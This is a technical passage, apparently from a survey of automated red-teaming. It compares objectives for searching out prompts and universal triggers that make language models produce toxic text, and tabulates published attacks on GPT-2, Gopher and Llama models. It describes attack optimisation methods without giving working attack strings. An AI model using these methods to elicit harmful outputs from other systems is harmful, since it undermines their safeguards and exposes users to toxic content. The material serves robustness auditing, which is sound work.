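The program samples outputs, scores them, and treats each one as a temporary target sentence, raising its likelihood in proportion to its score. The classifier only has to return a number. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the same as in a search with a fixed target, so first-order ranking works too. If the classifier also takes the prompt as input, as the one for the Gopher chatbot did, the exact gradient has an additional term for the prompt's direct effect on the score.

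Perez and colleagues used the same identity to train the Gopher attacker, but took the gradient with respect to the attacker's weights instead of the prompt. A program that changes the prompt directly also needs gradients from the target model.

Dividing the gradient by S(x) gives the gradient of log S(x). In this form, all the objectives raise log-likelihoods and differ only in the weight they give each output.

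| Objective | Weight on ∇log p(y \| x) |
|---|---|
| one fixed target | 1 for the target |
| target set of K sentences | 1/K for each target |
| joint search, λ = 1 | 1 for the current output, which the search can replace |
| log of the average score | p(y \| x) · r(y) / S(x) for every output |

At prompt A, the target set gives t1 and t2 50 percent of the weight each. The log of the average score gives them 33 percent each, and u and b 17 percent each. The benign output b scores only 0.01, but it gets as much weight as the unlisted insult u because it is common.

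Subtracting a baseline corrects this. The probabilities of all outputs add up to one, so the average of ∇log p(y | x) is zero, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves the true gradient unchanged. With the average score of 0.055 as the baseline, b gets a score of about −0.045 and the search lowers its likelihood, while t1, t2 and u get scores of about 0.85. A baseline also reduces the noise when the program estimates the gradient from a few samples.

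Like the Gopher attacker, a search that follows this gradient gets little guidance while toxic samples are rare. Sixteen samples from A include no toxic ones 44 percent of the time. At C, the gibberish samples score 0.99, so following the gradient makes gibberish even more likely.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how the average score relates to its logarithm when success is a matter of yes or no. If a sample succeeds with probability p, then

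log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k samples in a row all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, which equals p plus a constant. When p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the first term increases by 0.009 and the logarithm by 2.3, so the logarithm rewards progress on rare outputs much more.

For a single prompt, the same x maximizes S(x) and log S(x). When one trigger has to work after many user inputs, the trigger with the highest average S can differ from the one with the highest average log S. Suppose trigger 1 succeeds 30 percent of the time after each of two inputs, while trigger 2 succeeds 90 percent of the time after one and 0.1 percent after the other. Trigger 2 has the higher average success rate (45 percent versus 30 percent), but trigger 1 has the higher average logarithm (−1.2 versus −3.5). An auditor looking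 for a universal trigger would want trigger 1. Computing the logarithm still requires an estimate of p, which a batch with no successes doesn't provide.

### Fixed targets as a test of robustness

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that safety-trained models can look far more robust than they are when tested by searches for a fixed target sentence. They describe the fixed target as a biased special case of the policy gradient, in which the sampler always returns the same sentence with a score of 1.

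Their explanation is that the objective is inconsistent, meaning that a higher value doesn't always give a stronger attack. A better optimizer wouldn't fix this inconsistency. It also appears in the four prompts, where moving from B to A raises the average log-likelihood of the targets from −9.21 to −3.91 but cuts the share of toxic samples from 30 percent to 5 percent.

Geisler and colleagues argue that the average score is consistent, because with a well-calibrated judge it equals the probability of a harmful output. The two differ when the judge is poorly calibrated, as at prompt C, where the average score is 0.598 but the probability of a toxic output is 0.0002. With a fixed target, at least, the search can't change what the target means, since anyone can check whether the model wrote that sentence.

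Li and colleagues distinguish string elicitation, where the model has to produce an exact text, from rubric-based elicitation, where it has to produce any response that meets a description in ordinary language. Rubric-based elicitation corresponds to the average score, with the description and a judge in place of a toxicity classifier. It suits an auditor who can describe a harm but can't guess the wording.

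### The searches side by side

In most of the searches below, the same measure guided the search and determined whether it succeeded. The exceptions are the 2019 trigger, which was judged by reading samples, and the fixed comments, which were judged by exact match.

| Search | What the auditor needs beforehand | How the researchers judged success | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, trigger for GPT-2 | thirty racist sentences and the model's weights | people read 100 samples | harms unlike the listed sentences |
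| Jones and colleagues, reversing GPT-2 and GPT-J | one exact comment and the weights | the greedy completion matches the comment | all other toxic outputs |
| Li and colleagues, investigator for Llama-3.1 8B | many exact strings and the computing power to train a model | the greedy completion matches the string | harms outside the strings |
| Perez and colleagues, Gopher chatbot | a classifier for offensive replies | the same classifier | nonsense prompts and subjects that the attacker drops during training |
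| Casper and colleagues, GPT-2-XL | labels for the model's own sentences | the classifier that supplied the labels | harms absent from the labeled sentences |
| Hong and colleagues, GPT-2 | a hate-speech classifier | the same classifier | harms other than hate speech |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 | a hate-speech classifier and example prompts | the same classifier | prompts that only sometimes draw a toxic reply |
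| Jones and colleagues, joint search on GPT-2 and GPT-J | a toxicity value for every token and the weights | the greedy completion contains a token with a high value | insults in harmless words and toxic text that appears only in samples |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-2 and three larger models | a list of offensive words | a sampled output contains a listed word | insults without a listed word |
| Hardy and colleagues, GPT-2 | a toxicity classifier and opening lines from Reddit | the same classifier | most toxic replies to polite prompts |
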